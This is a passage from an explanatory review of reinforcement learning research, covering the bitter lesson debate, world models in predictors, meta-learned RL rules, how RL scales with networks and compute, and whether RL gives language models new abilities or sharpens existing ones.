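The model that the theorem guarantees is also limited in what it can predict. For example, if a barometer and the weather change together at every step, an agent pursuing goals needs to predict the two jointly, but doesn't need to know which affects which. If someone then jams the barometer's needle, only an agent that knows the causal direction can tell that this won't affect the weather. An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt showed that adapting to enough changes of this kind requires a causal model. Coping with a changed environment therefore takes strictly more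 knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one.

### Good predictors with poor models

Systems trained only to predict offer a different test. Zhu points out that ordinary text describes events, actions and their consequences, so learning to continue it gives a language model some training in predicting consequences. Researchers disagree about whether the result counts as a world model, and Richard Sutton says it does not. Keyon Vafa and colleagues have studied the question in smaller settings where the correct model is known exactly.

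*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always proposed legal turns, but the street map reconstructed from those turns contained streets that don't exist, some of them physically impossible. The networks' performance also broke down when they were forced to take detours.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) applied the same question to planets. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained them by forces, from which he could derive Kepler's laws and much else. The researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict orbits, which it did accurately, and then examined how it extrapolated to new tasks. If it had discovered Newtonian mechanics, it should have extrapolated from the quantities that matter in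 Newton's theory, but it showed little tendency to do so.

The network in that experiment may still have had a model. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) repeated the experiment in a simplified form and found that the kind of model the network learned depended on how many past positions it was given. It learned a Keplerian model from a long record, but when given only the last two positions, it learned a Newtonian one and computed gravitational forces internally. Two successive positions give a planet's location and velocity, which are what is needed to predict its next position with Newton's laws, but two points are too few to trace the curve of its orbit. A network can evidently predict well with a coherent model other than the one the researchers were looking for. This explanation fits the impossible streets of New York less well.

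Small errors add up over many steps here, as they do in a planner's model. If a navigator makes a legal turn 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete only about 37 per cent of 100-turn journeys without an illegal turn. An average score also hides errors in places that the test journeys rarely reach.

This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies to agents that succeed at every goal up to a given depth. The theorem implies that an agent whose choices encode a badly wrong model must do badly at some deep goals, even if it handles common ones well. The taxi networks fit that pattern, since they handled ordinary routes but failed on detours.

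## What does the bitter lesson claim, and does the record support it?

A capable agent may need a model of its world, but that doesn't mean its designers should write it. Richard Sutton, who designed Dyna, thinks designers do better in the long run to let the agent learn for itself than to build in their own knowledge. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computation had far outperformed methods built on human knowledge of the problem. He called the lesson bitter because researchers had wanted the human-centred approach to win. The short essay draws its evidence from the history of AI research on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and contains no experiments.

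### Why computation should win

The argument starts from the price of computation. Because the price falls exponentially, Sutton writes, far more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Most researchers have nevertheless worked as if their supply were fixed. With a fixed supply, human knowledge would be one of the few ways to get better results. He then makes four observations about the past:

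1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run the improvement levels off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Cheaper computation wouldn't be enough without the third observation. Suppose expert knowledge lets a chess program play as well as a general program that uses 100 times as much computation. If the price of computation halves every two years, the general program will reach that level in about 13 years on the budget the expert program needs today. But the expert program can run on the new computers too, and it will still be 100 times as efficient. The general program will overtake it only by gaining more from the extra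 computation.

Sutton gives several reasons why this tends to happen. Built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use. Researchers who spend time encoding knowledge have less time for scaling, and they become attached to their approach. Sutton accepts that knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle, but he thinks the contents of minds, including our ideas about space, objects and symmetry, are too complex to write down. He concludes that designers should build in only the methods an agent can use to discover such things for itself.

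Sutton expects search and learning to keep improving as computation grows. Search is a form of planning, so his argument favors planning as well as trial-and-error learning. He argues against relying on designers' knowledge of things like chess strategy or vowel sounds. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with Sutton and his business partner Khurram Javed, Javed says that planning is important, but that agents should plan with simulators they have made themselves. His view supports model-based planning in which the agent learns the model.

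### What people still built into the winners

Sutton's first case is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. He credits its victory to "massive, deep search". At its peak, Deep Blue evaluated about 200 million positions per second. But Michael Nielsen, in notes on Sutton's essay, points out that it judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert chess knowledge. For example, a rook is more useful on a file (a column of the board) with no pawn in its way. If the pawn in the way could capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the credit it gave for a clear file. Deep Blue's makers wrote that this rule was critically important in the second game against Kasparov. They based many other features on expert analysis of games that Deep Blue's predecessors had lost.

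Deep Blue therefore won by combining search with expert knowledge. AlphaZero later did without the expert features, but it came 20 years after Deep Blue and trained on thousands of specialised processors. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. A researcher who wanted to beat Kasparov that year was probably right to build in chess knowledge.

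Go fits Sutton's account better. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, MuZero did not use the game's rules inside its search, and each played better than its predecessor. DeepMind made other changes between these programs, so the gains don't show how much human knowledge had held them back. Still, removing that knowledge did not make the programs weaker overall. People designed the tree search that all of them use, but it also works for chess, shogi and Atari games.

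In speech recognition, Sutton points to a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Some entrants used knowledge of words, the vocal tract and phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states that produce sounds with certain probabilities. These statistical systems won, and deep neural networks later improved on them with more computation and less human knowledge. The change was gradual, however, and for decades recognisers based on hidden Markov models commonly used dictionaries in which people had spelled out the phonemes of each word.

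In computer vision, early programs searched for edges, simple solid shapes or other hand-defined features. Sutton says that modern networks have discarded all this and use only "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it can recognise a cat in the left corner after learning from cats in the right. Reusing the filter also greatly reduces the number of weights to learn. A layer with a separate weight for each pair of input and output pixels needs 100 million weights to turn an image of 100 by 100 pixels into another of the same size, whereas a filter of 3 by 3 pixels needs nine.

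Rodney Brooks, whose robots worked without complete models of their surroundings, replied to Sutton's essay a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He described convolution as a human design for coping with objects that can appear anywhere in the picture. He wrote that a network would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn this for itself. Nielsen adds that later image networks use somewhat different ideas that are still specific to images.

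As scale increases, some built-in ideas remain more useful than others. *Bias is the Absence of Data* gives an example from optical flow, the problem of working out how each part of a picture moves between two video frames. Researchers used to build in a table of how similar each part of one frame looks to each part of the other, which encoded the fact that a moving object keeps its appearance. With enough scale the table became unnecessary, presumably because a network can easily learn that fact. But it still helped to let the network search for the answer by refining its estimate in repeated steps.

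### Where the human effort goes

Brooks objects more broadly that learning systems only move human work elsewhere. People still collect and label huge training sets and design a suitable network for each problem. He mentions a network for self-driving cars that classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45-mph speed-limit sign. People don't make this mistake, he says, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in different kinds of light. A designer could build in that ability, called colour constancy, or assemble enough labelled images to teach it, and Brooks counts both as building in knowledge.

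Brooks is right that the human work moves, but it may also shrink. Deep Blue's rule about rooks and pawns was useful only in chess, while one person's idea for a convolutional network can serve thousands of image tasks. Brooks wants to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity, money and energy. By that measure, a company that needs one reliable sign reader might still do better to build in colour constancy.

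Brooks also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper. In 2019 some computer architects were reporting that the time to double the computation on a chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. But the computation developers used for training kept growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that it grew 4.1-fold per year for notable models. At that rate it grows more than a millionfold in ten years, while chip capacity would grow 32-fold under Moore's law, the historical doubling every two years or so. Most of the difference must come from larger budgets, longer training and chips specialised for neural networks.

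That weakens Sutton's explanation, which relied on falling prices, but not his observation that more computation gives better results. Budgets can't grow at this rate indefinitely. Nielsen expects the lesson to apply less over time, but guesses that computation per unit of cost could still improve by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades.

### When data runs short

Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, made a more precise objection. Clark (2019), in *Import AI 143*, quotes his view that the most fundamental lesson of machine learning is the trade-off between bias and variance. A learner with strong built-in assumptions makes systematic errors if they are wrong, while one with weak assumptions can fit almost anything, so it needs a lot of data to avoid fitting chance patterns in its sample. Welling concludes that designers can leave out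 human knowledge when they have enough data but need it when they don't. He gives self-driving cars as an example of a problem where computation isn't enough and designers have to build in some physics.

This objection explains why games dominate the case for the bitter lesson. In Go or chess, a computer can turn computation into data by playing millions of games against itself, but a car can't have millions of real accidents. Where experience is hard to collect, extra computation helps only if the agent can learn more from the experience it has, for example by fitting a model of its environment and practising with it. Welling himself thought that general intelligence would require model-based reinforcement learning.

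Sutton could reply that data grows as well, so the need for built-in knowledge is temporary. That has been true for many problems, but the need could last a few years or a century. Nielsen also quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who credits rapid progress in protein folding and molecular simulation to combining machine learning with knowledge such as symmetries. Rezende thinks the bitter lesson applies more where people's knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Chess strategy and vision fit that description, whereas the symmetries of physics are exact and easy to write down.

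### Who decides what is general?

The essay gives no test for telling a general method from built-in knowledge. Convolution looked like an insight about images before it succeeded, but Sutton now lists it among the few notions that modern networks keep. He also counts Deep Blue as a victory for search, despite its 8,000 features. History can't settle the dispute if critics can call any winning idea "human insight" and supporters can call the same idea "a general method".

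*Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) argues that most advances came from new structures that could make use of more computation, and that the plain networks of the 1990s could not classify a large modern image collection with any available amount of computation. Inventing such a structure takes human thought, but the structure may contain little knowledge of any particular problem, so it doesn't clearly fit either side of Sutton's original contrast between knowledge and computation.

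Nielsen also objects to the choice of cases. Nobody uses deep learning to build an operating system or a pocket calculator, and human insight has sped up the factoring of large numbers far more than Moore's law has. If these are excluded because "AI" means the problems that people have failed to solve by understanding them, learning methods will naturally have the better record. Nielsen also complains that "ultimately" gives no date, so Sutton's supporters can always say that a general method hasn't had time to win yet.

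Sutton has since clarified, in the interview with Sequoia Capital, that the lesson doesn't rule out sophisticated algorithms: "you want fancy algorithms that will scale with computation". He also says there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, as long as an agent can add to it. On this reading, the lesson allows convolution and any other method that keeps improving with more computation. (Sutton regards language models as both a positive and a negative example of the lesson.) This answers the charge that he ignores human ingenuity, but it makes the lesson harder to apply, since researchers may not know whether an algorithm scales until they have spent the money to scale it.

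### A learning rule that people didn't write

People designed Q-learning and the policy gradient, so these learning rules are themselves a kind of built-in knowledge. If Sutton is right, a rule found with enough computation should eventually beat them. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe such a rule, DiscoRL, which they also published in *Nature*. A neural network called the meta-network takes the place of the usual equations. It reads an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. The discovery process repeats three steps:

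1. Many agents, each in its own environment, learn for a while using the same meta-network.
2. The researchers' program estimates how well the agents perform.
3. The program calculates how to adjust the meta-network so that agents would perform better, and makes that adjustment.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it changes the agents roughly at random. Each agent also makes some predictions with no predefined meaning, and the meta-network sets their targets. After training, these predictions carried information about coming events, such as large rewards and how random the agent's policy would be.

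Oh and colleagues discovered one version of DiscoRL, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and another, Disco103, on those games plus two further groups of tasks. They report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on several demanding benchmarks, including environments not used during discovery. It improved as they added more environments of greater variety. Sutton predicts this pattern, but discovery took a lot of computation. *GREMLIN* (2026), a much smaller experiment that follows the same procedure, reports that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 processor cores. Finding the best reported Disco57 rule took about 34 billion steps of experience.

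People still chose the environments, the general form of the agents and the method for adjusting the meta-network. As Brooks would expect, human design shifted from the rule itself to the process for discovering it, but other researchers can now reuse the rule without repeating that process.

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103, which was discovered using agents that learned alone, on tasks where two or more agents have to cooperate. They compared it with MAPPO, a policy-gradient method that people designed for such teams. In a navigation task, Disco103 was behind MAPPO after about 131,000 steps but slightly ahead after a million. With unfamiliar partners in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, Disco103's agents scored 9.96 and MAPPO's scored 2.99, down from 18.49 with their usual partners. The two methods also used different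 network sizes and ways of storing experience, so these results don't isolate the effect of the learning rule.

Other researchers have used language models to rewrite reinforcement-learning algorithms. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) reports a median improvement of 39.8 per cent over its own version of soft actor-critic on 17 tasks. The gains range from 0.9 per cent on one walking task to 363-fold on a pushing task where the baseline had barely learned. This supports Sutton's claim less strongly than DiscoRL does, because language models are trained on what people have written about learning algorithms, whereas DiscoRL's meta-network started from random weights.

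### Gains that grow with scale

Sutton's clarified position implies that the most valuable ideas are those that benefit more from extra computation. Gundlach and colleagues tested something close to this in language model training. They measured each improvement by how much computation it saves, so a new method that matches the old one with a tenth of the computation has a gain of 10. An earlier estimate put the total gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000.

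At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues found only a fraction of that. They removed improvements from a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and found that most had saved less than half the computation. They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

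Extending these trends to the largest compute budgets of 2023, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to an early kind of Transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 352. Dividing computation better between larger networks and more text cut it by a further factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements by a combined factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the total when measured logarithmically.

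These results support the clarified lesson more than the original one. The Transformer is a human invention that became more valuable as computation grew. The smaller improvements kept saving about the same proportion of computation and didn't hinder progress, like the expert chess program that stays 100 times as efficient on any computer. But these improvements contain little specific knowledge of language, so the results don't show whether such knowledge becomes a handicap.

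The study also shows how the choice of baseline can make one idea look like steady progress. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers appears to become 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but its advantage over a standard Transformer stays constant at a factor of 2.

The largest network in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation and is sensitive to small errors in the measured trends. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap, and the study leaves out reinforcement learning. But if the pattern holds, an idea that matters greatly at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test, and researchers who can afford only small tests may discard it.

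### What would count against the lesson

A direct test would compare two copies of a learner, one with built-in knowledge of the problem and one without, tuned with equal care and trained with increasing amounts of computation. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of the debate over scale and structure, finds that people have mostly argued by assertion and isolated demonstration, and that no one has yet run a controlled experiment.

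If the copy without the knowledge caught up and pulled ahead, that would support Sutton's third observation. If the informed copy always needed a tenth of the computation for the same performance, the knowledge would be a lasting advantage instead of an obstacle. A lead that grew with computation would be stronger evidence against him, and physics may offer an example. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that ordinary deep learning is almost hopeless for some problems in lattice field theory, a way of simulating particle physics on a grid, but works once researchers build in the symmetries. Cranmer suspects that learning without them takes exponentially more data and computation.

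Supporters of the lesson would also have to name in advance the built-in knowledge they expect to disappear. *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson* reports that Vincent Sitzmann has done this for computer vision, predicting that systems will stop using even explicit camera poses (the position and direction from which a camera takes each picture). If the best vision systems still rely on these poses after training computation and data have both grown a thousandfold, that would be evidence against the strong form of the lesson.

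## Does reinforcement learning improve predictably with more computation?

Sutton's clarified lesson favours algorithms that keep improving with more computation. For years, it was doubtful that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks as policies or value functions, met this description. Image and language models improved steadily as they grew, but larger networks often made reinforcement learning agents worse. Agents that controlled simulated robots usually had networks of only two to five layers.

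### Why larger networks failed to help

When a network learns to label photographs, the correct label for each photograph stays the same throughout training. A Q-network learns from targets based on its own estimates, because the Q-learning update takes the next state's value from a recent copy of the same network. These targets change whenever the program updates the copy, and if the copy is wrong, the network learns to reproduce the mistake.

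In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) trained Q-networks of different widths and measured their error on both the training data and held-back transitions. Each update averages over a batch of transitions, so a larger batch makes the update more precise. In narrow networks, larger batches reduced the training error but could increase the error on the held-back transitions. Fu and colleagues explain that a narrow network has to use the same internal features for many situations, so fitting one value precisely disturbs others, which later become targets themselves. Wide networks could use much larger batches before the error on held-back transitions rose.

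To check that the targets were the cause, the researchers trained a second network only to copy them. When a narrow network produced the targets, even a wide second network did badly on the held-out transitions.

*Stop Regressing* (2024) notes, however, that simply adding parameters can hurt value-based agents. In its method, the network assigns a probability to each of several ranges of possible values, as a classifier does with labels, instead of predicting one number. With the usual squared error, a mistake of 100 produces a gradient at the network's output ten times as large as a mistake of 10. The classification loss limits the size of that gradient. On variants of the Atari game Asteroids, agents with this loss improved more reliably as their networks grew.

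Normalised architectures address a related problem, which is that long training can leave a network less able to learn new targets. This loss often occurs alongside large weights. SimbaV2, the architecture in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), rescales the network's weights and internal features to a fixed length so they can't keep growing. It also normalises the rewards and uses a classification loss. SimbaV2 was one of two architectures that let Fu and colleagues study networks up to 4,096 units wide.

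### Predicting how much experience an agent needs

A designer can also spend computation by updating the network more often on the same experience, as van Hasselt and colleagues did with Rainbow. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured what the extra updates gain. Let σ be the number of updates per real step, and D the number of real steps the agent needs to reach a chosen score. They found that

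D(σ) ≈ D_min + (β/σ)^α

where D_min, β and α are constants fitted to the task and the chosen score. Suppose D_min is 100,000 steps, α is 0.5, and the second term is 400,000 at one update per step. The agent then needs 500,000 steps at σ = 1, 300,000 at σ = 4 and 200,000 at σ = 16. Going from one update per step to sixteen cuts the experience by 60 per cent but raises the total number of updates from 500,000 to 3.2 million. No amount of computation brings the experience below 100,000 steps.

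Rybkin and colleagues tested this on 12 simulated control tasks with three algorithms. Curves fitted to runs that used less data or computation predicted the results of runs that used more, and the best σ for a larger total budget. But the predictions depended on reducing the batch size and learning rate as σ increased. Settings tuned for one value of σ worked less well at others, which may be one reason these methods had a reputation for scaling unpredictably. The study kept each network's size fixed, and the networks were small compared with language models.

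### A thousand layers

*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains from making networks deeper. Its agents learn to reach goals, such as a position in a maze, without demonstrations or a hand-designed reward. They use contrastive reinforcement learning, in which a critic is given a state and action from one recorded journey and learns to pick out a later state of that journey from among states of other journeys. To do this well, the critic has to learn which places the agent can reach from where it is. The policy then learns to choose actions that the critic rates as likely to lead to the goal.

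The researchers compared networks of 4 to 64 layers on simulated robots, scoring each agent by how many of 1,000 time steps it spent near its goal. Deeper networks scored 2 to 5 times as high on robot-arm tasks, more than 20 times as high in long mazes, and more than 50 times as high on some humanoid tasks. The largest ratios are partly due to the shallow networks' very low scores. The humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal when controlled by a 4-layer network, but walked there upright with a 16-layer one.

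Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. In one maze, a humanoid with a 64-layer network struggled to get around a wall, while one with 256 layers learned to vault over it. Scores in that maze were still improving at 1,024 layers, although the policy network had to stay at 512 because training became unstable when it was deeper. Jumps like these are hard to predict from small experiments, unlike the smooth curves of Rybkin and colleagues.

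A further experiment separated the effect of network depth on learning from its effect on the experience collected. One network acted in the environment while a deep and a shallow network both learned from its records. The deep learner did far better than the shallow one when the acting network was deep, but both did badly when the acting network was shallow, because the records covered too little of the environment.

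The gains from deeper networks don't extend to reinforcement learning in general. Wang and colleagues found that methods with updates like Q-learning's stopped improving or got worse beyond four layers. Contrastive learning gained little from depth when it learned from a fixed dataset. Contrastive learning's advantage may come from its training signal, which compares many states at once and doesn't depend on values the network has just predicted.

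### A curve with a ceiling

Language models start reinforcement learning with large networks that pre-training has already shaped, so network size is less of an obstacle. The practical question is how far further training will improve them. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it, where a GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor. They trained models on mathematics problems with checkable answers and measured the pass rate, the share of correct attempts, on 1,000 problems kept out of training. The pass rate R after computation C followed an S-shaped curve:

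R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The ScaleRL recipe combines existing techniques. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a batch size of 768, the fitted values were A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. With a batch size of 2,048, they were A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours. In the table, both runs are assumed to start from a pass rate of 0.30.

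| GPU-hours | Gain so far, batch 768 | Gain so far, batch 2,048 | Pass rate, batch 768 | Pass rate, batch 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 16,000 | 97% | 66% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 50,000 | 99.7% | 93% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 98% | 0.61 | 0.64 |

For example, at 8,000 hours with the smaller batch, (2,542/8,000)^1.92 is about 0.11, and 1/1.11 is 0.90. A researcher who stopped at 16,000 hours would choose the smaller batch and miss the larger batch's better result at 100,000 hours. Khatri and colleagues connect such reversals to the bitter lesson. Fitting the curve can reveal them before the long run.

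They tested this by continuing the large-batch run to 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and a fit to the whole run gave 0.655. A power law, the usual curve for pre-training, fitted to the same early data wrongly predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. Three repeated runs of ScaleRL suggested that the ceiling has a margin of error of about 0.02.

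### What raises the ceiling?

Khatri and colleagues found that these choices could raise the ceiling:

- A larger model. One with 16 expert sub-networks reached a ceiling of 0.710, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the computation.
- Longer answers. Raising the limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645.
- Larger batches, as in the table.
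- The formula for the update. Replacing one common policy-gradient loss, DAPO, with another, CISPO, raised the ceiling considerably in early tests.
- More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The programs that generate answers and those that update the network calculate slightly different probabilities, and rounding makes the mismatch worse.

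Other choices, including how to average the loss over answers and how to scale the rewards within a batch, mainly changed the speed. Running generation and training in parallel also mainly improved speed, because processors spent less time idle.

The division is less clear than it looks. When Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time in the complete ScaleRL recipe, the ceiling hardly changed, even when they reversed the choice of loss or arithmetic precision. An improvement may therefore raise the ceiling only when it fixes a weakness in the rest of the recipe. The more precise arithmetic still helped in the larger model, though.

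The ceiling is also specific to a particular model and set of problems. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve does not directly measure performance on other tasks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tried the S-curve on a wider range of tests, along with a simpler curve in which every doubling of computation adds the same amount to performance. Both fitted the first 200 training steps almost equally well, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic scale.

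The team then roughly doubled the computation. A model trained only on mathematics stayed close to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off, in line with the S-curve. Predictions were good for mathematics but much less reliable for coding and planning. A developer who sees steady gains over a short run can't tell from the curve alone how close the model is to its ceiling.

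### How much computation do laboratories use?

Khatri and colleagues give figures for 2025. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours, equal to 3.75 per cent of its pre-training computation, for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning computation more than tenfold between its models o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

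A laboratory can afford tenfold increases in reinforcement learning only while its spending on it is small relative to pre-training. If it started at DeepSeek's 3.75 per cent of pre-training spending and made two such increases without enlarging pre-training, it would spend 3.75 times as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. After that, its reinforcement learning budget could grow only about as fast as its total budget.

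Meta published a scaling trend with its model Muse Spark in April 2026. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta found that training scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of reinforcement-learning steps. Steps can't be converted into computation without knowing the batch size, answer length and model size.

### New ability or sharper use of old ability?

A higher pass rate can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate these possibilities by giving the model many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is

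Pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a base model, which has had pre-training but no reinforcement learning, solves one problem 50 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first problem 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt (Pass@1) rises from 25.5 to 45 per cent, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts falls from almost 100 per cent to 50. The model is now more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems when given many attempts.

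Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but fewer when given many. They questioned whether the training gave models any reasoning ability that the base models lacked.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues replied the same year with ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for much longer, about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. They reported that it found solution strategies beyond those of its base model. In their view, earlier studies had stopped training too soon or tested problems on which the base model was already strong.

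Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in 2026 when they trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most often, the success rate rose for a single attempt but fell for 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a task the base models rarely solved, Qwen's success rate rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent for a single attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent for 1,024. Adding coding problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of the change on one coding test. The effect of reinforcement learning therefore depends on the base model, the training problems and the test, and neither pattern holds in general.

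The researchers also compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after training, generating 16 answers per question each time. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which looks like sharpening. Yet 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that none of the base model's 16 answers had used. On one programming question, all the base model's answers compared pairs of occurrences directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search, which repeatedly halves the list being searched.

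Sixteen answers are too few to show that a strategy is new, because one that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in them. Cheng and colleagues also proved, in a simplified mathematical setting, that changing how often a model picks existing strategies can raise or lower its success over many attempts. This shows that sharpening could explain the wider coverage, but the proof assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't show that training never creates new ones.

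Allowing a model many attempts also gives it more chances to guess the right answer. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a common test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Cheng and colleagues cite Xumeng Wen and colleagues, who found that checking the reasoning as well as the final answer can change the comparison between base and trained models.

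Reinforcement learning can create new abilities outside language models, as it did in the Sokoban network. Many small policy-gradient updates can add up to behaviour the original network would almost never have produced. How often current training does this in language models is an open question. The distinction between creating an ability and making an existing one more reliable also matters less to users than it seems to. A solution that a model finds once in a million attempts is of little use, so training that makes it appear in half of attempts is valuable even if the solution isn't new.

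### How much can a reward teach?

The amount of information in rewards may explain why sharpening is so common. A pass/fail result with success probability p carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. At p = 0.5 this is 1 bit. At p = 0.001 it is about 0.011 bits, because the learner already expects failure and nearly always gets it. The model needs about 88 such attempts to receive one bit, and each attempt may take thousands of tokens. In pre-training, by contrast, every token of text supplies a target. If the network gave the correct next token a probability of one in eight, that token alone carries 3 bits.

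The philosopher Toby Ord has used this argument to question how efficiently reinforcement learning can improve language models. Wang and colleagues describe a similar worry about robots, where a single reward may follow a long series of observations and must be used to train many parameters. Longer tasks make the problem worse, because an attempt that takes ten times as many tokens and still ends in one pass/fail result yields at most a tenth as much information per token.

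The usual method for training reasoning models makes rare successes even harder to learn from. It generates a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If each answer has a 0.001 probability of being correct, all the answers in a group of 16 will fail 98.4 per cent of the time. All the rewards then equal the average, so the group contributes nothing to the update.

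One reply is to use a curriculum that starts with easier problems and adds harder ones as the model improves. This can keep the success rate near one half, where a result carries 88 times as much information as at a success rate of 0.001. ScaleRL does part of this by dropping problems once the model solves them at least 90 per cent of the time, which raised the ceiling in one of Khatri and colleagues' tests. But for some goals, such as proving a famous conjecture, nobody may know which problems of intermediate difficulty to include.

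Another approach is to make the feedback denser. A program can run 20 separate tests on a piece of code and report each result, or a second model can grade every step of a proof. The agent learns more from the extra scores only if they track real progress, and if the grader is wrong, the agent can learn to produce steps that merely look right. AlphaZero's searches also supply denser feedback, as do learned world models, and Wang and colleagues' critic gets much of the same benefit from matching states.

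Another problem with the argument is that some bits are more useful than others. Much of the information in a page of text is about its exact wording, while a reward indicates whether the task succeeded. Choosing among 16 strategies that a model already knows takes at most 4 bits, so even sparse rewards can greatly improve performance if the model learned a good strategy in pre-training. Learning a complicated new skill from rewards alone takes far more information.

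## Should agents start from human data or from their own experience?

A language model has usually trained on trillions of tokens of human writing before it receives its first reward. This order seems sensible because rewards carry very little information, and pre-training gives the model some abilities for them to strengthen. Richard Sutton thinks human text is the wrong place to start. He and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, want agents to learn mainly from their own experience. Others reply that human text makes learning from experience workable. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants agents to learn mostly by watching the world.

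### The era of experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) divides the recent history of AI into periods. In the "era of simulation", agents such as AlphaZero learned by practising in games with exact rules and clear rewards, but nobody managed to make them work in the open-ended real world. In the "era of human data", language models became far more general by imitating people, but lacked AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself. Silver and Sutton expect the next era to combine that ability with the generality of language models.

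Silver and Sutton argue that human data is running out in mathematics, coding and science, where it matters most. Developers have already used most of the text in these fields that could improve a strong model, or soon will. Text also can't contain discoveries that nobody has made, and it passes on people's mistakes. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton think agents will have to do the same.

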